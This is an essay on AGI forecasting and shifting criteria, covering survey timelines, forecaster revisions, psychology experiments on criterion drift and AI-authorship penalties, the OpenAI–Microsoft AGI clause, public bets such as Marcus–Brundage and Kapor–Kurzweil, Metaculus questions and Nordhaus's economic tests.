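The date by which researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. It moved another 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out. The 2023 date fell within the range of 2040 to 2050 that experts had given on a different questionnaire in 2012 and 2013.

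In 2016 researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2025. In 2023 they gave the same chance for 2027. Of 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Some of these delays may come from the method, because Grace and colleagues kept every old task on the list, even if AI could arguably do it already, and fitted each answer with a curve that allows only future dates. If researchers had expected AI to do a task by 2021 and it did so on time, the 2023 survey would still have produced a date after 2023.

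The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is far larger than any change over time. In 2023 it was 69 years. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. One possible reason is that, before answering, participants asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and about which job would be automated last. Also, only participants asked about tasks were told to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science.

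The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Grace and colleagues gave half the participants a probability and asked for a year, and gave the other half a year and asked for a probability. Answers from the first group implied a 50% chance of machines that can do every task within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

The forecast dates for tasks and for occupations both moved earlier between 2016 and 2023. Comparing the 2016 date for tasks with the 2023 date for occupations would wrongly suggest that the milestone had moved 55 years later.

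The surveys also asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than people at all professions soon after it could do every task, which is closer to Good's intelligence explosion. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that this would happen within two years and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years. The 2016 figures were 10 and 50 per cent, so these estimates hardly changed even though researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner.

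### New dates and new definitions in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May by a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction). The report defines AGI unusually exactly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

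The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are close to the 2047 of the researchers' survey, but they leave out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it would move the experts' date for even odds to the late 2050s, a rough figure because it combines the medians of separate answers.

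The institute compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise if people move to other work or improve with the help of AI. This fixes the problem Narayanan and Kapoor raised when they called humans a moving target. But the panel will decide by majority vote whether AGI exists, and its members could become stricter about what counts.

The panel's short-term forecasts already looked too cautious. The panel also predicted results on a test by METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

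Other forecasters gave much earlier dates for easier milestones. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecaster expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030. Grace and colleagues use the same phrase but include physical work, whereas the AI Futures Project counts only mental tasks.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has long given roughly even odds of "Minimal AGI" by 2028. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, a much lower standard than the panel's. In a 2011 interview with Kruel, he gave even odds by the same year but used a different criterion, AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

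Hassabis's definition of AGI requires the full range of human mental abilities, yet he has narrowed his forecast to two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. So definitions can't explain all of the gap between the company founders and the panel. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about forecasters in general in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a paper first drafted by language models. They find that people with similar training still disagree when they look at the same data. They also find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. They treat this agreement as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent, but the people who use these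 methods follow the same news and read each other's work.

### The AI 2027 authors' revisions

Survey results can change because different people respond, so it also helps to track individuals. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks forecasters who gave at least two dates. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 most moved them later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. It cautions that some forecasters changed their definition of AGI between forecasts.

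Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, have moved their dates in both directions. They postponed them during 2025. In January 2026 several newspapers exaggerated this delay, and the AI Futures Project corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The newspapers had compared an old most likely year with a new median, and these can differ even in a single forecast. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 45 per cent later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029. A journalist who reported the first figure and then the second would describe a two-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

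By April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their median dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reason was that AI was handling longer tasks on METR's test sooner than they had expected. Kokotajlo now thought the length of those tasks was doubling every four months.

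He also lowered the proxy he used to predict the Automated Coder milestone, without changing the milestone itself. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to handle three-year tasks with 80 per cent success, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new pace, out of a total change of about a year and a half.

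In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again reported slightly earlier dates and estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*. It also changed the basis of the forecasts, which now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The forecasters had previously been unclear about this, and some had already been making that assumption. Any who had not could now give an earlier date without having changed their beliefs about the technology.

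Forecasters who sometimes move their predicted dates earlier and sometimes later are easier to trust than those who always postpone. A forecaster who already expects to postpone at the next revision should change the date now. The best way to test forecasters is to track the probability they give for a fixed year, such as 2030, because a median date drifts later as time passes without the event.

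Over the past year and a half, most forecasters underestimated AI progress, which is the opposite of the error the complaint suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, and that AI experts were also too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. Todd includes himself among those who underestimated progress.

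### Tetlock's "right but early" and other defences

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what experts do when their forecasts fail. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades and later asked many of them to explain the results. Those who had been wrong often kept most of their confidence in the theory behind the forecast. Tetlock found that they relied on several defences:

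- The forecast depended on conditions that did not hold.
- An unexpected shock from outside changed the outcome.
- The event almost happened. An expert who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could point out that the 1995 referendum failed by about one percentage point.
- The forecast was right but early, and the event is still coming.
- Politics is too unpredictable for a single failure to mean much.
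- It was the right mistake to make, because underestimating the danger would have been worse.
- The forecast gave only a probability, and the less likely outcome happened to occur.

Any of these can be true, but Tetlock was suspicious because experts used them so selectively. Those who had been wrong were keen to say they had almost been right, while those whose forecasts came true seldom said it had been close.

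AI 2027's new assumption is an honest version of the first defence, because the condition was stated before the result was known. It still makes the forecast harder to refute, because the forecast won't have failed if governments slow AI down and no Automated Coder appears.

"Right but early" is a better defence for a forecast about technology than for one about politics, because an invention can still arrive after its predicted date, whereas an election can't be rerun. Kurzweil predicted telephones that translate speech by 2009. Nobody was selling one in June of that year, but by December several phone apps could translate speech, so it would be petty to call the prediction a failure.

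A forecaster can use this defence for as long as the invention remains possible. Kurzweil didn't say that a few years' delay was acceptable until the results were in. Forecasters can avoid this problem by stating in advance how late is too late. The allowance should also fit the length of the forecast, since five years is half of a ten-year prediction but only an eighth of a 40-year one. Kurzweil has a particular reason to be strict about dates. He says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, even when their inventors can get them to work.

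## Experiments on how people shift their criteria

The experts Tetlock interviewed were explaining forecasts they knew had failed. People can also change a standard without noticing, and then asking them whether they changed it doesn't help. Psychologists can detect the change by having people judge similar items early and late in a session and comparing the answers.

### Dots, faces and research proposals

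Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, each for half a second. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and the students pressed a key to say whether each one was blue. At first, half the dots came from the bluer half of the range. That share stayed the same for one group, while for the other it began to fall after 200 dots and reached 6 per cent after 350.

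The first group judged each shade at the end much as they had at the start. The second group began to call some dots blue that they had earlier rejected, mostly in the middle of the range, where the colour was ambiguous. Levari and colleagues plot the shift as a pair of curves and give no single percentage for it. They estimate the difference between the groups at 12.5 in the units of their statistical model, which do not convert simply into a number of dots. The 95 per cent interval runs from 8.9 to 16.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

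The researchers then tried to prevent the shift. In one experiment, they warned students that blue dots would become less common, but the students shifted anyway. In another, they told two groups to give the same answer whenever a dot reappeared, and also offered one of those groups $10 for each student who ranked among the five most consistent in the study. Both groups still shifted. The model estimated that the shift was about 30 per cent smaller with the instruction and bonus than with no instruction, but larger with the instruction alone than with none. The experiment had only 91 students across four groups. The bonus was also small, and a larger one might do more.

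A sudden drop in the share of blue dots had much the same effect as a gradual one. When the share rose from 6 to 50 per cent, the shift reversed, and students rejected dots they had earlier called blue.

The effect also appeared with more complicated judgments. In an experiment with 48 students, the half who saw threatening faces become rarer began to see neutral faces as threats. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and read 240 research proposals. For half of them, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, and this group came to reject more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieved itching.

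### From dots to machines

Levari and his colleagues think that people judge each item against others they have seen recently. If people judge machines this way, they may raise their standards without meaning to. Someone who checks a chatbot's answers for mistakes may start to count clumsy answers as mistakes once real mistakes become rare. Someone looking for impressive results may lose interest in results that would once have qualified, because such results have become common.

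The experiments are less relevant to the singularity itself, since there are no earlier singularities to compare it with. They also suggest that drift matters most in borderline cases, because a machine that only just meets a criterion is much more likely to be judged to fall short than one that exceeds it by a wide margin.

The shift can also go the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in most earlier research, people who rarely saw a target became less willing to report one and so missed more of them. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of novices and experts who looked for cancerous blood cells, reports that the direction can depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. Levari's students could not get this feedback, because there is no objectively correct answer to whether a purplish dot is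 blue. Many arguments about AI also lack such an answer, including whether a program "really" understands chess. A critic who predicts that the program will lose, however, soon learns if the prediction was right.

The later dot experiments repeated the original result, but the same team ran them all on small groups of students. In *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a listing by the open-science group FORRT, a researcher who wants to replicate the work calls the effect robust and asks for collaborators.

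Even a real shift in criteria is not always a mistake. Levari and his colleagues say that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime declines. Some milestones should also change with circumstances. Researchers designing a new benchmark want tasks that are hard for current machines, so the standard has to rise as machines improve. But a person who said in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence made a fixed claim, and familiarity with chess programs is no reason to reinterpret it.

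The students shifted their criteria within a single session and could not look back at their earlier answers. An expert on AI may go years between statements, which leaves more time for criteria to shift, but can also reread what they published. The experiments make it plausible that experts shift their criteria without noticing, but confirming that this happened requires the expert's own statements.

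### What people value in humans after reading about AI

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin studied people's reactions to AI directly. They became interested when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players and people discussing it kept bringing up what AI could not yet do. Santoro told Simmons that these people "often seemed defensive" (*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, 2023).

Santoro and Monin ran five studies with 5,111 participants. They started with 20 human traits. They considered ten of these shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and the other ten distinctive to humans, such as a sense of humour, morality and love. A survey of 200 people supported this division. Respondents scored humans above AI on every trait, narrowly on the shared ones and by a wide margin on the distinctive ones.

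In the main test, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential various traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave distinctively human traits higher ratings. Ratings also rose in experiments designed to rule out other explanations, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Merely mentioning advances in AI was enough to raise them. Santoro and Monin's summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, gives the direction of the change but not its size, so readers can't tell from it whether the change was large enough to matter outside the laboratory.

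Santoro and Monin had also expected people who had just read about AI to downgrade the traits that humans share with it. But these people thought shared traits such as logic were as essential to being human as other people did, and only gave more weight to traits that machines seemed to lack. This differs from the historical complaint that an ability stops counting as intelligence once a machine has it.

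The studies measured beliefs about human nature, not machine intelligence. Someone can think that love is essential to being human and still accept a machine that doesn't love as intelligent. Different people also read the two articles. The difference between the groups is good evidence that reading about AI affected the average rating, but nobody in the main test gave one answer and later a different one, as Levari's students did.

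The participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became popular, when it was easier to believe that machines couldn't have humour or personality. More humanlike machines may have a different effect. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines show social and emotional abilities, people credit them with a humanlike mind and then see other people as less human. When the machines had abilities incompatible with human ones, people saw humans as more human. If this is right, people may stop looking for new differences as AI becomes more like them.

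### The same work with an AI label

Researchers can test more directly whether people downgrade an achievement because a machine produced it. They give everyone the same work and change only what people believe about its maker.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. People rated writing lower when they believed it came from AI. The average drop was 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, which would turn a score of 70 into about 66.

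For *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4. The passages had correct, false or no authorship labels. The labels produced a bias of 13.7 percentage points in favour of writing labelled as human. Thirteen AI models given the same task showed a bias of 34.3 points. Wounded human pride can hardly explain the models' bias, though they may have learned it from human writing.

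Most of these experiments compare different groups, but *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) mentions one in which the same people rated an image before and after learning that AI had made it. They rated it lower the second time. This comes closest to someone admiring an achievement and then taking the admiration back.

Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 unlabelled pictures, 26 of them made by AI, and judged whether a person or AI had made each one. The median participant was right 60 per cent of the time. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if they had chosen it as their favourite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. In every group, from those who most disliked AI art to those who most liked it, between a third and two fifths chose an AI picture as their favourite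 and believed a person had made it.

People may assume that a picture so good must have been made by a human, or they may prefer pictures they believe a human made. The data cannot fully separate these explanations. The first would help sceptics keep their opinion of machines without moving any milestone, because they would credit the machine's best work to people.

### When lower ratings affect behaviour

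An AI label seems to change people's stated opinions more reliably than their behaviour. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to judge three slogans encouraging people to drink water. They attributed the slogans to either marketing software that used AI or a marketing professional. People who saw the AI label rated the slogans lower and found judging them slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person shown the human label would find the task more meaningful than a random person shown the AI label only about 52 per cent of the time. The AI label also made people 3.4 percentage points less likely to suggest a slogan of their own. About 26 per cent of all participants suggested one, so this effect is larger than the one on meaning, but it came mainly from the Dutch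 sample.

An earlier experiment found the opposite effect on effort. As Nikolova and colleagues report, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the same story by GPT-4 and told some of them that a human had written it. Those who believed ChatGPT had written it rated it lower but were willing to pay just as much to read the ending. Among those who went on to a typing task, people who had seen the AI label typed about 19 per cent more words. A poor rating is therefore an unreliable guide to what people will do next. The difference in effort between the two experiments does not count as a failed replication, because copying text is a different task from inventing a slogan.

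*Creative destruction* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI designers outcompeted human ones in a market for computer games, even though some of the buyers knew which games came from AI. People who watched the AI design a game then made better games themselves, so they seem to have learned from it.

A low rating for AI art also doesn't necessarily reflect a low opinion of the machine's ability. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) describes a common belief that a work contains something of the person who made it. Someone who holds that belief can admit that a machine paints as well as a person and still value its painting less, much as they might value a letter less if they learned that a friend had not written it. They would be inconsistent only if they had earlier said that only the picture mattered.

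### Arguments and proofs

An argument's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so authorship should matter less for arguments than for paintings. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 people read comments containing logical fallacies. The comments had either no label or one of four labels ranging from fully human to fully AI. People were more likely to accept the faulty reasoning when it was labeled as written by a human, with or without help from AI.

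This is a bias, but the people who were suspicious of AI made fewer mistakes, possibly because the comments were faulty. A reader who rejected everything with an AI label would do well at spotting fallacies but would also reject sound arguments. An experiment that included sound arguments could test whether the label makes people more careful or only more hostile.

This problem is harder in mathematics because AI proofs can differ from human proofs in substance. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which other results they cite, and finds that AI proofs are nearly twice as similar to each other as to human proofs. A mathematician who dislikes an AI proof may therefore be reacting to how it is written as well as to the label.

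*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) presents a thought experiment about two identical papers, one written without AI and the other entirely by AI. Only readers of the first can presume that somebody engaged with the argument. They can prefer the first paper for this reason and still accept that the AI proved the theorem in the second.

Psychologists could carry out the thought experiment by giving mathematicians the same proof, labelled as the work of either a human or a machine. They would need to ask separately whether the proof is correct, whether it is worth publishing and whether its author is intelligent. If the label changed only the answers about publication, that would show that mathematicians value human engagement. If it changed the answers about correctness, they would be applying a stricter standard to machines.

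## Criteria fixed in advance: bets, contracts and economic tests

People who put a milestone into a contract or a bet can reread the original wording later, unlike the students who judged Levari's dots, who could not look back at their earlier answers. If the wording is public, anyone else can read it too.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence only to the technology OpenAI built before AGI. By OpenAI's own account, quoted in Fortune (2024), OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have no commercial rights to it. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a decision that its own board would make.

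By 2019 OpenAI had described AGI in three ways. Its 2018 charter refers to "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its 2019 contract with Microsoft uses almost the same words but in the singular, "a highly autonomous system", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), which appeared when the contract became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. A hundred programs, each better than people at one kind of work, might satisfy the charter but not the contract. When OpenAI announced the partnership, it described something even harder to achieve, a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert.

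None of these descriptions includes a way to measure "most economically valuable work". In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a profit threshold the year before. According to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Willison treats this as a new definition, but The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as a condition added to the old one, which would mean that the companies had made the criterion harder to meet.

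They did so in private and before AI had met the original criterion, so they weren't demanding more after a success. The new condition was a strange test of intelligence. An AI that outperformed people at everything would fail it if competition kept prices low, and a narrow but very lucrative system might pass. The reported wording referred to the ability to make the profits, so an optimist could claim to have met the condition before any money came in.

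The companies changed the judge next. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Three things had different end dates:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
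- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier.

With the panel in place, OpenAI could no longer decide alone. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for not naming the panel's members or the criteria it would use.

On 27 February 2026, in a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it had not changed. Two months later the companies replaced the agreement. Microsoft announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI published the same terms. Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concludes from the phrase about technology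 progress that the AGI clause no longer applies.

Over seven years, the companies reportedly raised or replaced the criterion once, changed the judge once, and then stopped using the milestone. The dates of 2030 and 2032 are not forecasts of AGI, so the companies did not postpone the milestone. Microsoft said the new terms offered greater predictability, which is a plausible motive, since tying billions of dollars to a vague word risks a lawsuit.

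The last change came just over four months before OpenAI's president said in September that he thought AGI had arrived. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration by the company would have gone to the panel and could have ended the payments to Microsoft. By September, a declaration would have changed neither the payments nor the licence, so he could make the claim without anyone having to test it. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), a Chinese commentary, also describes this order of events. The order meant that the panel never had to give a verdict, but it doesn't show that the companies dropped the clause because they expected AGI.

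### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet on 30 December 2024. In Marcus and Brundage, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that AI able to perform eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Shortened, the tasks are:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately.
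2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
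9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human help. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel that both men accept will decide what was feasible by the end of 2027, so AI can pass a task even if nobody tried it. The two men left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

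If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At face value, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or 91 per cent. But both men promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, so the odds mainly express Brundage's confidence.

The rule of eight makes the bet much harder for Brundage than it looks. Tasks 7, 8 and 9 all require prizeworthy work, and if AI fails all three, it can complete at most seven tasks and Marcus wins. A reader pointed out under the original post that these tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance. That figure is out of date because they made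 their forecasts long before AI solved famous mathematical problems.

The bet still has a year to run, and the judges may take months after that. Some AI results from 2026 are relevant but don't exactly match its wording. Astra's near-perfect score on one version of the ARC games suggests it could do well at task 4, though those games are much smaller than most commercial ones. Astra also formalised OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the kind of work task 10 requires. The judges would have to decide whether solving Navier–Stokes counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

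Marcus and Brundage have changed the wording twice and marked both changes. They specified that the obituaries should match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. They also softened task 10 after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. AI now has to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, but only papers whose proofs rely on results that are already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics or that require only a limited amount of reading beyond them. They have not yet set that limit, which they list as "TBA".

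When Jensen Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so (Fortune, 2026) and pointed to the ten tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had also helped to write a definition of AGI based on the abilities of a well-educated adult. The dates support Marcus, because the bet is older than that definition and he took the tasks from essays he wrote in 2023 and 2024.

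But Marcus did change how he used the list. In the bet, passing eight tasks is strong evidence that an AI is general. An AI that fails could still be general, just as most people have general intelligence but could not write a Pulitzer-winning book. When Marcus cites the list against a claim that AGI has arrived, he treats a sufficient condition as a necessary one, which is a higher standard than he and Brundage agreed on.

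### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation hosts the bet on its Long Bets website, and the winner's chosen charity gets the money.

Turing's description of his game left many details open, so Kapor and Kurzweil wrote detailed rules. Three judges each hold typed conversations with one machine and three people, for two hours per candidate. Each judge then decides which candidates are human and ranks all four by how human they seemed. To pass, the machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Even a perfect imitator could fail, since it would sometimes rank below two of the people by chance.

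The rules also define "human" to exclude anyone who has enhanced their intelligence with a computer, inside or outside the body, or with genetic engineering. This stops either side from arguing later that people and machines have merged too far for the comparison to make sense. Kurzweil therefore signed a document that treats a person using a computer differently from a person without one, years before he started calling phones brain extenders.

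Jones and Bergen reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, but their conversations lasted five minutes and the bet requires two hours, so their result does not decide it. Kapor can insist on two hours without changing the rules he signed, but an enthusiast who awards Kurzweil the win based on the five-minute test would be loosening them.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus is a forecasting website where each question has written rules for judging the result, called resolution criteria. In 2020 it opened two questions about when AI would become general.

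The easier one is about a "weakly general" system. A single system must pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition, and score at least 90 per cent on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to. It must also score higher than three-quarters of test-takers on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and explore every room of the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

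The harder question requires an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound as well as text. The AI must also answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems on its first attempt and, given a suitable robot body, assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. The assembly task makes these criteria stricter than definitions such as Legg's, which cover only mental tasks.

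These criteria are unusually concrete, but some are now hard to apply. Nobody has held the Loebner competition for years, so forecasters have to imagine what its judges would have accepted. To prevent memorised answers, the rules allow no more than a handful of old SAT papers in a system's training data, but companies now train models on so much of the web that an outsider can hardly check this. A model could therefore excel at all four tasks while forecasters still argued about whether the easier question had resolved.

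By 2025 the median forecast for the harder question had moved decades earlier, to the early 2030s. The criteria and the forecast history are on the same page, so readers can check whether the wording changed when the date did.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear in economic statistics as a singularity approached, whereas bets and forecasting questions are tied to a specific achievement. He defined a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI would sharply accelerate economic growth. He released *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* as a working paper in 2015 and published it in a journal in 2021.

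In his account, everything depends on how easily computers can replace other things. Suppose an economy produces goods with capital (machines, buildings and software) and labour. Economists call the ease of replacing one with the other the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model,

capital's income / labour's income = A × (capital / labour)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where A is a constant. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, so the ratio is 0.5, and the amount of capital per worker then grows fourfold. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, the ratio doubles to 1, and capital's share rises to a half. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, the ratio falls to 0.125, and capital's share drops to 11 per cent.

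If σ is above 1, a society can keep adding machines without labour becoming a bottleneck. If σ is below 1, the scarce human part of the work takes a growing share of income and holds back growth, however cheap computing becomes. Capital's share of income therefore shows which of these cases the economy is heading towards long before growth explodes. Nordhaus derived several such signs and checked them mainly against American data.

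| What Nordhaus measured | Why it would change before a singularity | Had it changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on information goods | People would buy so much more computing as it got cheaper that they spent a larger share of their money on it | No |
| Growth in productivity | Better computers would raise output faster and faster | No |
| Capital's share of income | Machines would do more of the work | Yes, slowly |
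| Capital relative to output | People would invest ever more in machines | No |
| Computers and software as a share of all capital | Information technology would replace other equipment | Yes, slowly |
| Growth in wages | Each remaining worker would have far more capital to work with | No |

Only two of these signs had moved in the right direction, and he calculated that at their pace a singularity was still at least about a century away. The draft and the journal version reached the same conclusion, but both used data from before ChatGPT, so anyone using the tests to judge the AI of 2026 would need newer figures.

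Critics of the singularity can't easily make these tests harder after the fact, because statistical agencies collect the data for other purposes. But other events can produce the same signs. A boom in building data centres would raise computers' share of all capital even if the AI earned nothing. The wage test also depends on people still having useful work, since wages could stagnate if AI could do every job cheaply. The tests suit Kurzweil's decades of fast growth better than Good's intelligence explosion, because if a laboratory's AI began to improve itself very quickly, the national accounts might not show it until months later.

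### Turning "humans can edit their own genome" into a criterion

A claim that sounds precise can still leave a lot unstated. Aguilera Briones points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much help and effort are allowed. Similarly, a reader could date "humans can edit their own genome" to 2013, when researchers first used CRISPR to edit human cells, to 2018, when twins with edited genomes were born, or to 2023, when the first CRISPR therapy was approved. A reader could also say it hasn't happened, because nobody can redesign a complex trait.

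To settle the question, a forecaster could write:

> By 31 December 2035, at least 10,000 adults will have chosen to receive a treatment that changes the DNA sequence at a preselected place in cells inside their own bodies. A treatment counts only if a peer-reviewed study has confirmed the change by sequencing cells taken from patients at least a year afterwards. Patient numbers will come from companies' reports to drug regulators. Three geneticists, named by both sides before forecasting begins, will decide by majority vote by 30 June 2036. If the records do not show 10,000 patients, the answer is no.

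Each clause blocks at least one way of changing the claim later.

| Clause | What an enthusiast can no longer do | What a sceptic can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| **Kind of edit:** a preselected place in cells inside the body | Count older gene therapies that add DNA at random places, or cells that technicians edit in a laboratory | Demand a change to every cell, or one that children inherit |
| **People:** 10,000 adults who chose it | Point to one famous patient, or to an embryo that could not choose | Say that the treatment is still too rare to matter |
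| **Evidence:** sequencing after a year, and regulators' records | Rely on a press release | Keep asking for longer studies |
| **Judge:** three geneticists named beforehand | Grade their own forecast, as Kurzweil did | Reject the judges because of their verdict |
| **Date:** the end of 2035, with "no" as the default | Say that the forecast was right but early | Put off the decision until more data arrive |

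The first clause leaves out Casgevy because technicians edit the cells outside the patient's body. Some readers may reasonably think it should count, and they can write a second criterion that includes it. It is much better to have this argument in 2026, when neither side knows who would benefit, than in 2035.

### What a fixed criterion can miss

The forecast would come true even if all 10,000 patients had taken a one-time treatment for high cholesterol, which is far from what someone who imagined people redesigning their minds and bodies was expecting. If doctors instead cured a million people by editing their blood cells in laboratories, the forecast would be wrong, even though genome editing had transformed medicine.

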